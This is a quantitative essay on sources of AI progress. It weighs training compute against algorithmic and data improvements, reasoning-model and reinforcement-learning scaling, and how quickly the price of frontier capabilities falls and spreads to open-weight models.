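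The gains from newer data and newer recipes seem to overlap, as they did in the ablations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a gain of 12× and the newest recipe 3.7×, which would combine to about 44× if they were independent. But Patel and Han's figure for changing both at once is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. They still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding the separate effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

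The experiment supports the view that better data explains much of the measured progress, at least in small models, but it may overstate the role of data at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one can learn from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same passages many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps at low compute but does harm when compute is high enough. This would be a case where β is smaller than α.

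Small experiments could therefore overstate the importance of data and understate that of architecture. Repeating the test with much more compute would give a fair comparison, and Patel and Han also recommend this.

### If compute stopped growing

Sanderson and colleagues argue that limits on chips would not stop algorithmic progress, because some methods work at any scale. Their experiments support this, but the gains they measured at fixed compute were modest compared with those attributed to the transformer at 2023 compute budgets.

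A limit on compute could also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look unimpressive until someone has tested it with a lot of compute. Forethought gives the example of a world that hasn't discovered transformers. With today's compute, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so somebody would probably notice its advantage soon.

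These arguments suggest that algorithmic progress would be slower than in the past if compute were fixed. However, Forethought also argues that larger budgets may already have made many untried methods worthwhile, in which case progress could continue for some time after compute stopped growing. Experiments on past inventions can't show how many such methods remain.

### Evidence from 809 models

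In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson instead compared models that developers had released. They collected training compute and test scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores are from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and are adjusted for guessing. Neil Thompson also supervised the study by Gundlach and colleagues, so the two papers come from the same laboratory.

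Their regression is

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + remainder

where *y* is the adjusted score as a fraction. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to it, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, and the developer term measures each company's own advantage. The remainder covers everything else about a model.

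Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress added 0.69. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)). In the regression, all of this gain came between the first and middle periods.

The 7.5× figure also depends on which models are included. The published coefficients imply 2.2× for the 122 models from major developers. If we split these models in half by compute, the gain is 1.7× for the smaller ones and about 51× for the larger ones. Only the figure for the larger models is statistically distinguishable from no progress.

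Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of extra compute had grown, as it would if newer methods scaled better. The coefficient on compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was smaller than its standard error, so the test neither confirms nor rules out scale dependence. It also does not cover the switch from LSTMs, which came years before these models.

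The sample contains less information than its size suggests because most of the models are adapted versions of others, and 770 of them derive from 211 base models. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across the whole sample, while 47% remains unexplained.

### Did frontier compute really rise 5,000-fold?

The paper's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The underlying estimates are 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last. These are shares of each model's score, not of the improvement from one model to the other.

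Mertens and colleagues report that the improvement amounted to a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3. Compute alone would therefore have produced a larger improvement than the total.

This calculation relies on a rise in training compute from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 5,000-fold. The starting figure is sound, because Meta disclosed that Llama 2 70B had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying their product by six gives a training compute of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI has disclosed neither number for GPT-4.5, and for large closed models Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain.

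They also repeated the analysis without those estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model in the last period. Compute was still the largest contributor, but their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, can't be right. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours. Even at the H800's full 8-bit speed, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is only enough time for a third of the operations in their figure.

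The likely cause is that the calculation counts all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute then rises only about fourfold from Llama 2, not nearly eightyfold, and contributes less than the 7.5× from shared progress. The check therefore doesn't support the claim that compute dominated. (A full correction would also recount the other mixture-of-experts models and refit the regression.)

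The estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high for the same reason, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's design. The remainder of −1.3 is consistent with an overestimate, since it means that, relative to Llama 2, GPT-4.5 performed as if it had used 1/44 of the compute the regression assumed. An inefficient model would produce the same remainder, so this doesn't prove the estimate is wrong.

Starting from Llama 2 also exaggerates the rise, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. If compute at the frontier grew 4–5× a year, it rose only about 12-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. The next table shows how the result changes if we count only compute and the 7.5× from shared progress.

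| Rise in frontier compute | Compute's share of the gain | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000× | 81% | 19% |
| 250× | 73% | 27% |
| 12× | 55% | 45% |

The 250-fold case is an illustration in which GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one-twentieth of what Mertens and colleagues assume. An error of that size is plausible, since Epoch AI considers its own figure for GPT-4 uncertain by more than a factor of 20. In the 12-fold case, compute's share is close to the 58% that Ho and colleagues found for 2014–2023.

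If we replace the 7.5× with the 51× for larger models, compute's share falls to 68% even with a 5,000-fold rise. Compute was probably still the largest source of progress at the frontier in these years, but the evidence for a share as high as 80–90% is weak.

### Technique matters more in small models

Below the frontier, better methods clearly contributed more. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after adjusting for guessing. In early 2023 this was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less. The reduction is 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

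Compute fell while the score rose slightly, so it can't explain the improvement. In the regression, shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds and Nvidia's advantage over Google added 0.8.

Part of Nvidia's advantage comes from a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then training what remained on the larger model's outputs. The 10^21.4 FLOP figure covers only this training and, as with DistilBERT, leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

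Developers may also have focused on particular skills. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found a larger shared gain (11× instead of 7.5×) and much wider differences between models from the same company.

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and their main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models because they had no measure of the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten models, frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute.

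## Did reasoning models change the balance after 2024?

Reasoning models shifted the balance from larger training runs towards better post-training and longer answers, at least for a time. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored far higher in August 2025 than GPT-4.5 had in February, probably with less training compute. Hardware still mattered, because reinforcement learning, experiments and long answers all need chips. Much of that computing happens outside the final training run, so the usual estimates don't include it.

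### How a reasoning model learns

To make a reasoning model, developers give a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a competition maths problem or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. A checker marks them right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. The resulting chain of steps helps the model break a task into parts, recognise mistakes and correct its approach, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. (MIRI is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.)

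Models learn slowly through reinforcement learning because they may write thousands of tokens before a checker marks the final answer, whereas in pre-training they get a correction for every token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

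In return, the model can make good use of much longer answers. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, the accuracy of OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, rose from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute grew 100-fold. Over that range, accuracy was approximately

accuracy = 20% + 30% × log₁₀(*m*)

where *m* is the multiple of the starting inference compute. Ten times as much compute gives 50%, and the next 30 percentage points require another factor of ten.

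Brute force, such as making many separate attempts, can also give steady gains for each tenfold increase in compute, so the pattern doesn't prove that o1 used the extra compute cleverly. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* therefore treats OpenAI's graph as weak evidence that o1 does better than brute force, though its author guesses that it does.

### When did progress speed up?

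The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. When reasoning models first appeared, their fitted line was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months ahead at the slower rate.

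An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a similar acceleration but dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

| | Earlier analysis | Newer analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| Frontier models used | 17 | 23 |
| How Epoch AI divided them | At the date that gave the best fit | By type of model |
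| Slower rate, points per year | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster rate, points per year | 15.5 | 14 |
| Can the trend jump? | No | Yes |

The April date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. The earlier analysis used a single connected line, which could show a sudden jump only as a bend that began before the jump. In the newer analysis, the reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in about February 2024, before any reasoning model had come out.

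The earlier analysis also seems to misdate Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it lists with a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. In the newer table, the May version scores 127.2 and the September version 132.7, so Epoch AI probably matched the later version's score with the earlier version's date. This would tend to move the estimated bend earlier.

On the other hand, a contributor to the forum discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that several models that weren't trained to reason also lie on the faster trend. The newer data support this. The best score of a non-reasoning model rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in under a year, or about 11 points a year, with GPT-4.5. There are only a few of these models and their scores are uncertain, but they suggest that something besides reasoning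 was already speeding up progress.

The newer analysis can't isolate the cause either. Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the analysis largely compares earlier years with later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that, within a few months, developers used more inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning.

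That report found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. Progress may therefore have sped up less on other kinds of work. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no strong evidence of acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

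The faster trend has at least continued. The line fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 predicts a score of 165 for early September, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, 166.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next, but GPT-5 broke this pattern. It very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

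| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

The figure for GPT-4.5 is the least certain. It multiplies the GPT-4 estimate by ten, the increase in pre-training compute that tmychow reports in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so GPT-5 may have used anywhere from a tenth of GPT-4.5's training compute to about the same amount.

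More training compute can't explain why GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher, a gain that would have taken nearly two years at the non-reasoning rate. Epoch AI credits new post-training techniques and illustrates their effect with round numbers. A developer might previously have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, but the new techniques could give similar performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The saving is a rough estimate from limited data and differs between benchmarks.

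OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, which are all harder to provide for a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at programming.

GPT-5's success is consistent with pre-training still working, because post-training had become a cheaper way to get a better model. tmychow estimated the benefit of extra pre-training from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as expected from its extra compute.

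Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reasoning training, which raised the estimated training compute by only 18%. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, against 133.1 for V3. The difference equals about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate, and a larger pre-training run can't have caused it.

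### Less growth in the final training run

GPT-5 was part of a broader change in which the largest models were often not the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most models that led on performance used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 5× a year.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, estimated training compute grew about 1.6× a year. If methods and data improved 3× a year, as in the best-known estimate for earlier models, compute supplied 30% of the growth in effective compute by the logarithm rule. Had training compute grown 5× a year, it would have supplied 59%. Uncertainty about GPT-5's training compute alone puts the actual share anywhere from roughly zero to 46%, still below 59%. Faster progress in post-training would reduce compute's share further.

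This calculation leaves out inference compute and experiments. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. It guesses that GPT-4.5's final training run cost a little under $500 million, less than a tenth of the 2024 total. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* likewise concludes from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

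Researchers had to test many ways of doing reinforcement learning before they found ones that worked well. Those tests required compute, so better methods can depend on hardware even when they reduce the compute used in a final run.

Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again. By one estimate, post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, after which every further increase would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

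That prediction is hard to check because public estimates become scarce after GPT-5. The compute data in Epoch AI's earlier analysis stop at the end of 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, they include only a very likely lower bound of 10²⁵ FLOP, and they have no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Without comparable estimates for the leading models of 2026, we can't tell whether the shift away from larger training runs has lasted.

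### Better training or longer answers?

Much of the initial gain from reasoning models required longer answers. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the effect of reasoning training from the effect of answer length. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, a reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher than an ordinary model when their answers were the same length. Letting the reasoning model write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points. By this count, the extra inference compute accounted for 82% of the 34-point gain.

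On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, training alone added 9 points, but most of the improvement came from longer answers, which required more than ten times as much inference compute.

But the 82% depends on the order in which we add the two changes. Ord stresses that reinforcement learning is what lets a model use long chains productively. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an ordinary model gained nothing from writing 30 times as much. If we lengthened the answers first, we would attribute none of the 34 points to inference compute and all of them to the later change in training.

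| How we divide the 34-point gain | Credit to training | Credit to inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Count only training compute | 34 | not counted |
| Change training first, then lengthen answers | 6 | 28 |
| Lengthen answers first, then change training | 34 | 0 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley values) | 20 | 14 |

In practice, an ordinary model would gain something from extra inference compute, for example by making several attempts, so the last two rows overstate training's contribution. They still show why the same result can support opposite claims.

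The usual definition of algorithmic progress corresponds to the first row because it compares only training compute, so Epoch AI's newsletter counts the arrival of reasoning models as software progress. MIRI reports a compute-equivalent gain of 10× on three benchmarks. This is a saving for the developer, but it doesn't mean that the total computing needed to train and use the model fell tenfold. Ord points out that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so answers that cost 30 times as much can easily outweigh the savings from a cheaper training run.

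The gain from extra reinforcement learning can also be attributed to either compute or algorithms. Ord estimates that o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, used about ten times as much compute for this stage. If the stage grew from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, total training compute would rise by only about 9%. An analyst who looked only at the total would then attribute nearly all the improvement to better methods, even though compute for reinforcement learning had grown tenfold.

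### How much more can reinforcement learning add?

Ord argues that this cheap source of progress is running out. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, whereas the same increase in inference compute raised it from 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. To match the gain from *m* times more inference compute, a developer therefore needs *m*² times more reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times more to match a 100-fold increase in inference.

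OpenAI's later results fit the estimate reasonably well. During the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. Among the finished models, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance, as the rule predicts for a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, but this is weaker support because Ord infers GPT-5's reinforcement-learning compute from the improvement itself.

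The cost of each further step depends on how much compute the developer already uses for reinforcement learning. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09× |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8× |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× |

By Ord's rule, each step has the same benefit as letting the model write about three times as much. The early steps need very little extra compute for that benefit, but the last requires more than five times as much compute for the whole training run. A graph that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the model had already reached the third row. Epoch AI's estimate is less definite and puts Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute between 10% and 100% of its pre-training compute.

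In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before such increases became too expensive. He estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is rougher than the 10,000-fold one because it also relies on older research, some of it on board games, about how well inference compute can substitute for training compute.

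Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. That figure relies on slopes read from a few points on company graphs, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the cost. Better methods could also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI cites a study of smaller training runs in which Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an established algorithm for training reasoning models.

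If frontier developers achieved the same improvement over the methods used for o1, the disadvantage that Ord found would disappear, and 100 times more reinforcement learning would help about as much as 100 times more inference. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so we don't know whether its result holds at their scale. Even with the steeper slope, a developer that had reached the last row of the table would have to pay for almost the full increase each time.

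The index has continued to rise at about the same rate since Ord wrote, which is evidence against an early stall. But the continued rise can't settle the argument about reinforcement learning, because developers may have improved their methods, returned to larger pre-training runs or spent more on inference.

### Larger tasks or less efficient answers?

A model may use more inference compute because it needs longer to solve the same problem, or because it can now do a larger task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that only the first should count as improving performance by spending more on inference. For example, if one model costs $1 to do a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and a later model costs $10 to do a task that would cost $1,000, the cost per task has grown tenfold, but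 AI still costs 1% as much as human labour.

Redwood Research tested this with data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For tasks of that length, the cost of AI relative to human labour hadn't risen across successive frontier models. Even when Redwood limited AI spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months.

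This is good evidence that models have improved at a given relative cost. Ord had concluded that METR's data provide moderate evidence of exponentially rising hourly costs at the frontier. Epoch AI objects that he considered only models that were the best available at release, and so left out how much cheaper each capability later became.

Redwood's distinction doesn't change the result on MATH, however, because those problems stayed the same size and the reasoning model still needed up to 30 times as many tokens for most of its gain. Longer answers therefore explain the first jump to reasoning models better than they explain the progress since then.

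Later models have often needed fewer tokens for the same result. On FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million at a low reasoning setting. The cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive.

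## How quickly does a frontier capability become cheap and widely available?

The price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has recently fallen about 5–10× a year. At that rate, something only the best models can do today would cost a tenth as much in 12 to 17 months. People can often download an open-weight model of similar ability sooner. Cheaper chips explain perhaps a fifth of the fall in price, and better methods and competition explain most of the rest. But new frontier models usually cost more to run than the ones they replace, so a user with a fixed budget can still fall further behind the frontier.

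### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run language models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. These were a mock AIME mathematics exam, GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged.

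They counted tokens because a falling price per token can be misleading. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while a newer one costs $2 per million and needs 10,000. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the answer now costs 2 cents instead of 1.

They then fitted the equation

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(score) + *c* × *t*

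where *t* is the time in years and *c* is the yearly change in price among models with the same score. For GPQA Diamond, *c* is about −1.67, so the price of a given score fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The mathematics exam gives 11.7× a year. SWE-bench Verified gives 4.7×, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, which includes no fall at all.

These estimates leave out any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one. The exclusion makes sense for studying access, since a buyer who cares about price would ignore such a model. But it also produces some of the measured decline, because a new model enters the sample only if it improves on earlier ones in price or score. With all models included, the rates drop to 3.8× for GPQA Diamond and 7.0× for mathematics.

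Prices fell much faster for high scores on GPQA Diamond than for low ones, by 31× a year among the best models and 1.7× among the weakest group. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a similar spread in prices per token, from 9× to 900× a year depending on the level of performance. The fastest falls in that analysis were also the most recent, so they may not last. Prices seem to fall unusually fast in a capability's first year on the market, so projecting that rate over several years would be a mistake.

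### How much do cheaper chips explain?

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate price declines caused by better technology from those caused by competition. Any company with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so no host can charge much more than its costs for long. If prices fall faster across the whole market than among open-weight models, the difference is probably due to shrinking profit margins. They then divided the rate at which open-weight prices fell by the rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar, and attributed the rest to algorithms.

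The table applies this method to their published rates. The shares follow from the logarithm rule.

| Source of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics exam |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15× (9%) | 2.5× (37%) |
| Cheaper computing | 1.43× (21%) | 1.43× (15%) |
| Algorithms | 3.2× (70%) | 3.3× (48%) |
| All together | 5.3× | 11.7× |

If only chips improved, a tenfold fall in price would take about six and a half years. With hardware, algorithms and deployment all improving, it took about 17 months on GPQA Diamond and 11 months on the mathematics exam. Cheaper computing will spread today's capabilities, but most of the fall in price so far has come from algorithms and deployment.

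The figure for chips may be slightly too high. The researchers assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much each year. But the Epoch AI analysis they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would mean 1.3 times as much. With that figure, cheaper computing explains only 16% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 11% on the mathematics exam, and the part due to algorithms rises to about 3.5×.

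A more serious problem, which works in the other direction, is that price-performance counts only peak speed. Across the world's AI chips, peak speed grew 2.6× in a year while capacity to run agents grew 4.6×, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. If we credited chips with that whole difference, they would explain over half of the fall on GPQA Diamond, leaving about 1.8× a year for algorithms. This assumption is extreme, because the capacity figures cover a later period and tasks with very long contexts, whereas GPQA questions are short. Still, the figure for algorithms is what remains after the other two divisions, so it includes any error in them.

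The algorithmic figure of about 3× a year also depends heavily on which models are counted. It comes from open-weight models that offered good value at release. With all open-weight models included, the GPQA Diamond price fell only 1.2× a year, less than chips alone should have achieved. Most of the added models presumably weren't designed to be the cheapest way to get a high science score. The figure for good-value models is more useful for judging access, but it describes the best offers on the market rather than the typical model.

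### The best models cost more to run

While old capabilities got cheaper, the cost of setting a new record on these benchmarks rose 3–18× a year. Newer models were often larger and wrote longer answers. In an early case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The growth rates are rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Both trends can be true at once. If the price of a given amount of work falls tenfold but the next improvement requires 100 times as much work, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

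Suppose the best model costs $1 per question today, and that each year the price of the best model triples while the price of any fixed capability falls 10×. Next year's best model will cost $3 per question and take almost six months to fall to $1. The following year's will cost $9 and take more than 11 months. A user who can only afford $1 per question will see steady improvement, but will wait almost six months longer for each year's best model than for the previous year's.

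The delay lengthens by ln *r*/ln *d* years each year, where *r* is the yearly growth in the cost of the frontier and *d* is the factor by which the price of a fixed capability falls each year. If frontier costs rise 18× a year and fixed-capability prices fall only 5×, the delay grows by 1.8 years each year. These extremes may not come from the same benchmark, so they indicate a range of possibilities rather than a forecast.

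Gundlach and colleagues found an effect of this kind on GPQA Diamond, where progress at a constant price was about half as fast as when prices could rise. Budgets mattered much less on the other two benchmarks. In mathematics, models that cost $0.10 to test matched the $1 models of three months earlier. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of an answer, helped more with mathematics and programming.

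Higher bills partly reflect larger tasks. Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour for tasks of a length that they complete half the time. That is a bargain for an employer, but it doesn't help a student or small charity that would never have paid someone to do the work.

### Prices across the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures price declines more broadly and finds a much slower rate. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a given level of capability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 59%.

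Much of the difference from the 5–10× figure comes from the choice of models. The index covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones that cost-conscious buyers would avoid, and gives popular models no extra weight. In a check on 56 models in 2025, weighting them by use raised the estimated fall from about 7× to 21× a year. The subset is too small and unusual to be used to correct the main index, but the result suggests customers were moving towards models that had become better value.

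Buyers had to switch models to benefit. The list prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the index's total fall happened in February and September 2025. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the estimate is uncertain enough that there could have been a moderate decline.

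The capability scale is a further source of doubt. Six of its ten main benchmarks show signs that newer models had seen the test questions in training, which would make those models look like better value than they are. Leaving these benchmarks out hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the estimated fall in price to 29–32% a year. (Two models can keep their order while the gap between them shrinks, and the index depends on the gap.)

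The price of a completed task would be a better measure of access, since it includes the length of the answer. Zhu's first version, from August 2026, reported such an index, but the November version withdrew the result. Of the three series in the new version, one falls and two rise, and all are consistent with no change. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, made in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

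The best evidence on tasks comes from a different study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. As Zhu describes it, they compared models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and found that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about 13× a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't be used to test this because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest option at some point. A careful buyer who keeps changing models may well get close to the 13× annual reduction, but one who stays with the same model will get almost none of the savings.

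### Downloadable models and home computers

Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which also reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan had a model that performed as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February, which suggests that other followers are similarly close. Meituan claimed to have trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips.

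The four-month lag may understate the gap. Over the same period, open-weight models were an average of 8 points behind on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The two measures can differ when closed models improve in jumps, because an open-weight model may match the leader of four months ago just after a new leader has moved far ahead.

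People can download the largest open-weight models, but running them takes a server with several expensive chips, so most use them through a hosting company. Models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card are further behind the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed it by a year or less. That lag is probably the better guide to how soon someone can use a frontier capability privately, without paying for each answer.

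The delay for small models could be longer than benchmarks suggest. A small network has less room for general knowledge, so its developer has a strong reason to focus on the skills that benchmarks measure, such as mathematics and short programming problems. Distillation makes this easier because the developer chooses which of the larger model's answers to train on. The small model may then match last year's frontier on benchmarks but do worse on a long, unfamiliar task.

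If extra training for the tests added 4 points to a small model's index score without making the model more useful, then at 14 points a year the estimated delay would be more than three months too short. The earlier check for such training among leading developers found only a small effect, but it didn't focus on small models. Even the highest scores are an imperfect guide to practical work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

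### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a fast follower. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and Epoch AI dates the full version of o1 to 17 December. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, four months after the first models and about one month after the full o1. R1 scored 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above o1-mini's 136.6 but below the full o1's 142.7.

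R1 was also far cheaper. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts its running cost at roughly a tenth of the prevailing rate and attributes the difference to less precise arithmetic and a more efficient design. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was technical, because OpenAI's price included whatever margin it could charge as the only seller of such a model. In Zhu's index, R1 is one of the new models behind the large fall of February 2025. List prices for models already on sale hardly changed that month, so competition from R1 didn't immediately make o1 cheap.

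OpenAI soon alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't tell how much this contributed, if it happened, but the answer affects what we should learn from the four-month delay. If DeepSeek succeeded mainly through its own reinforcement learning, a skilled competitor can reproduce a new method within months of learning that it works. If copied outputs were essential, leading companies could lengthen the delay by restricting access to their models.

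Under either explanation, R1 would not have been cheap to build from scratch, because most of its training compute went into V3, the base model that DeepSeek already had. A company without a model like V3 would have needed much longer than four months.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. At the same time, a developer that still spends $4.6 million gets a better model than before, which they call the performance effect. This second effect keeps the largest investors ahead while their old capabilities spread.

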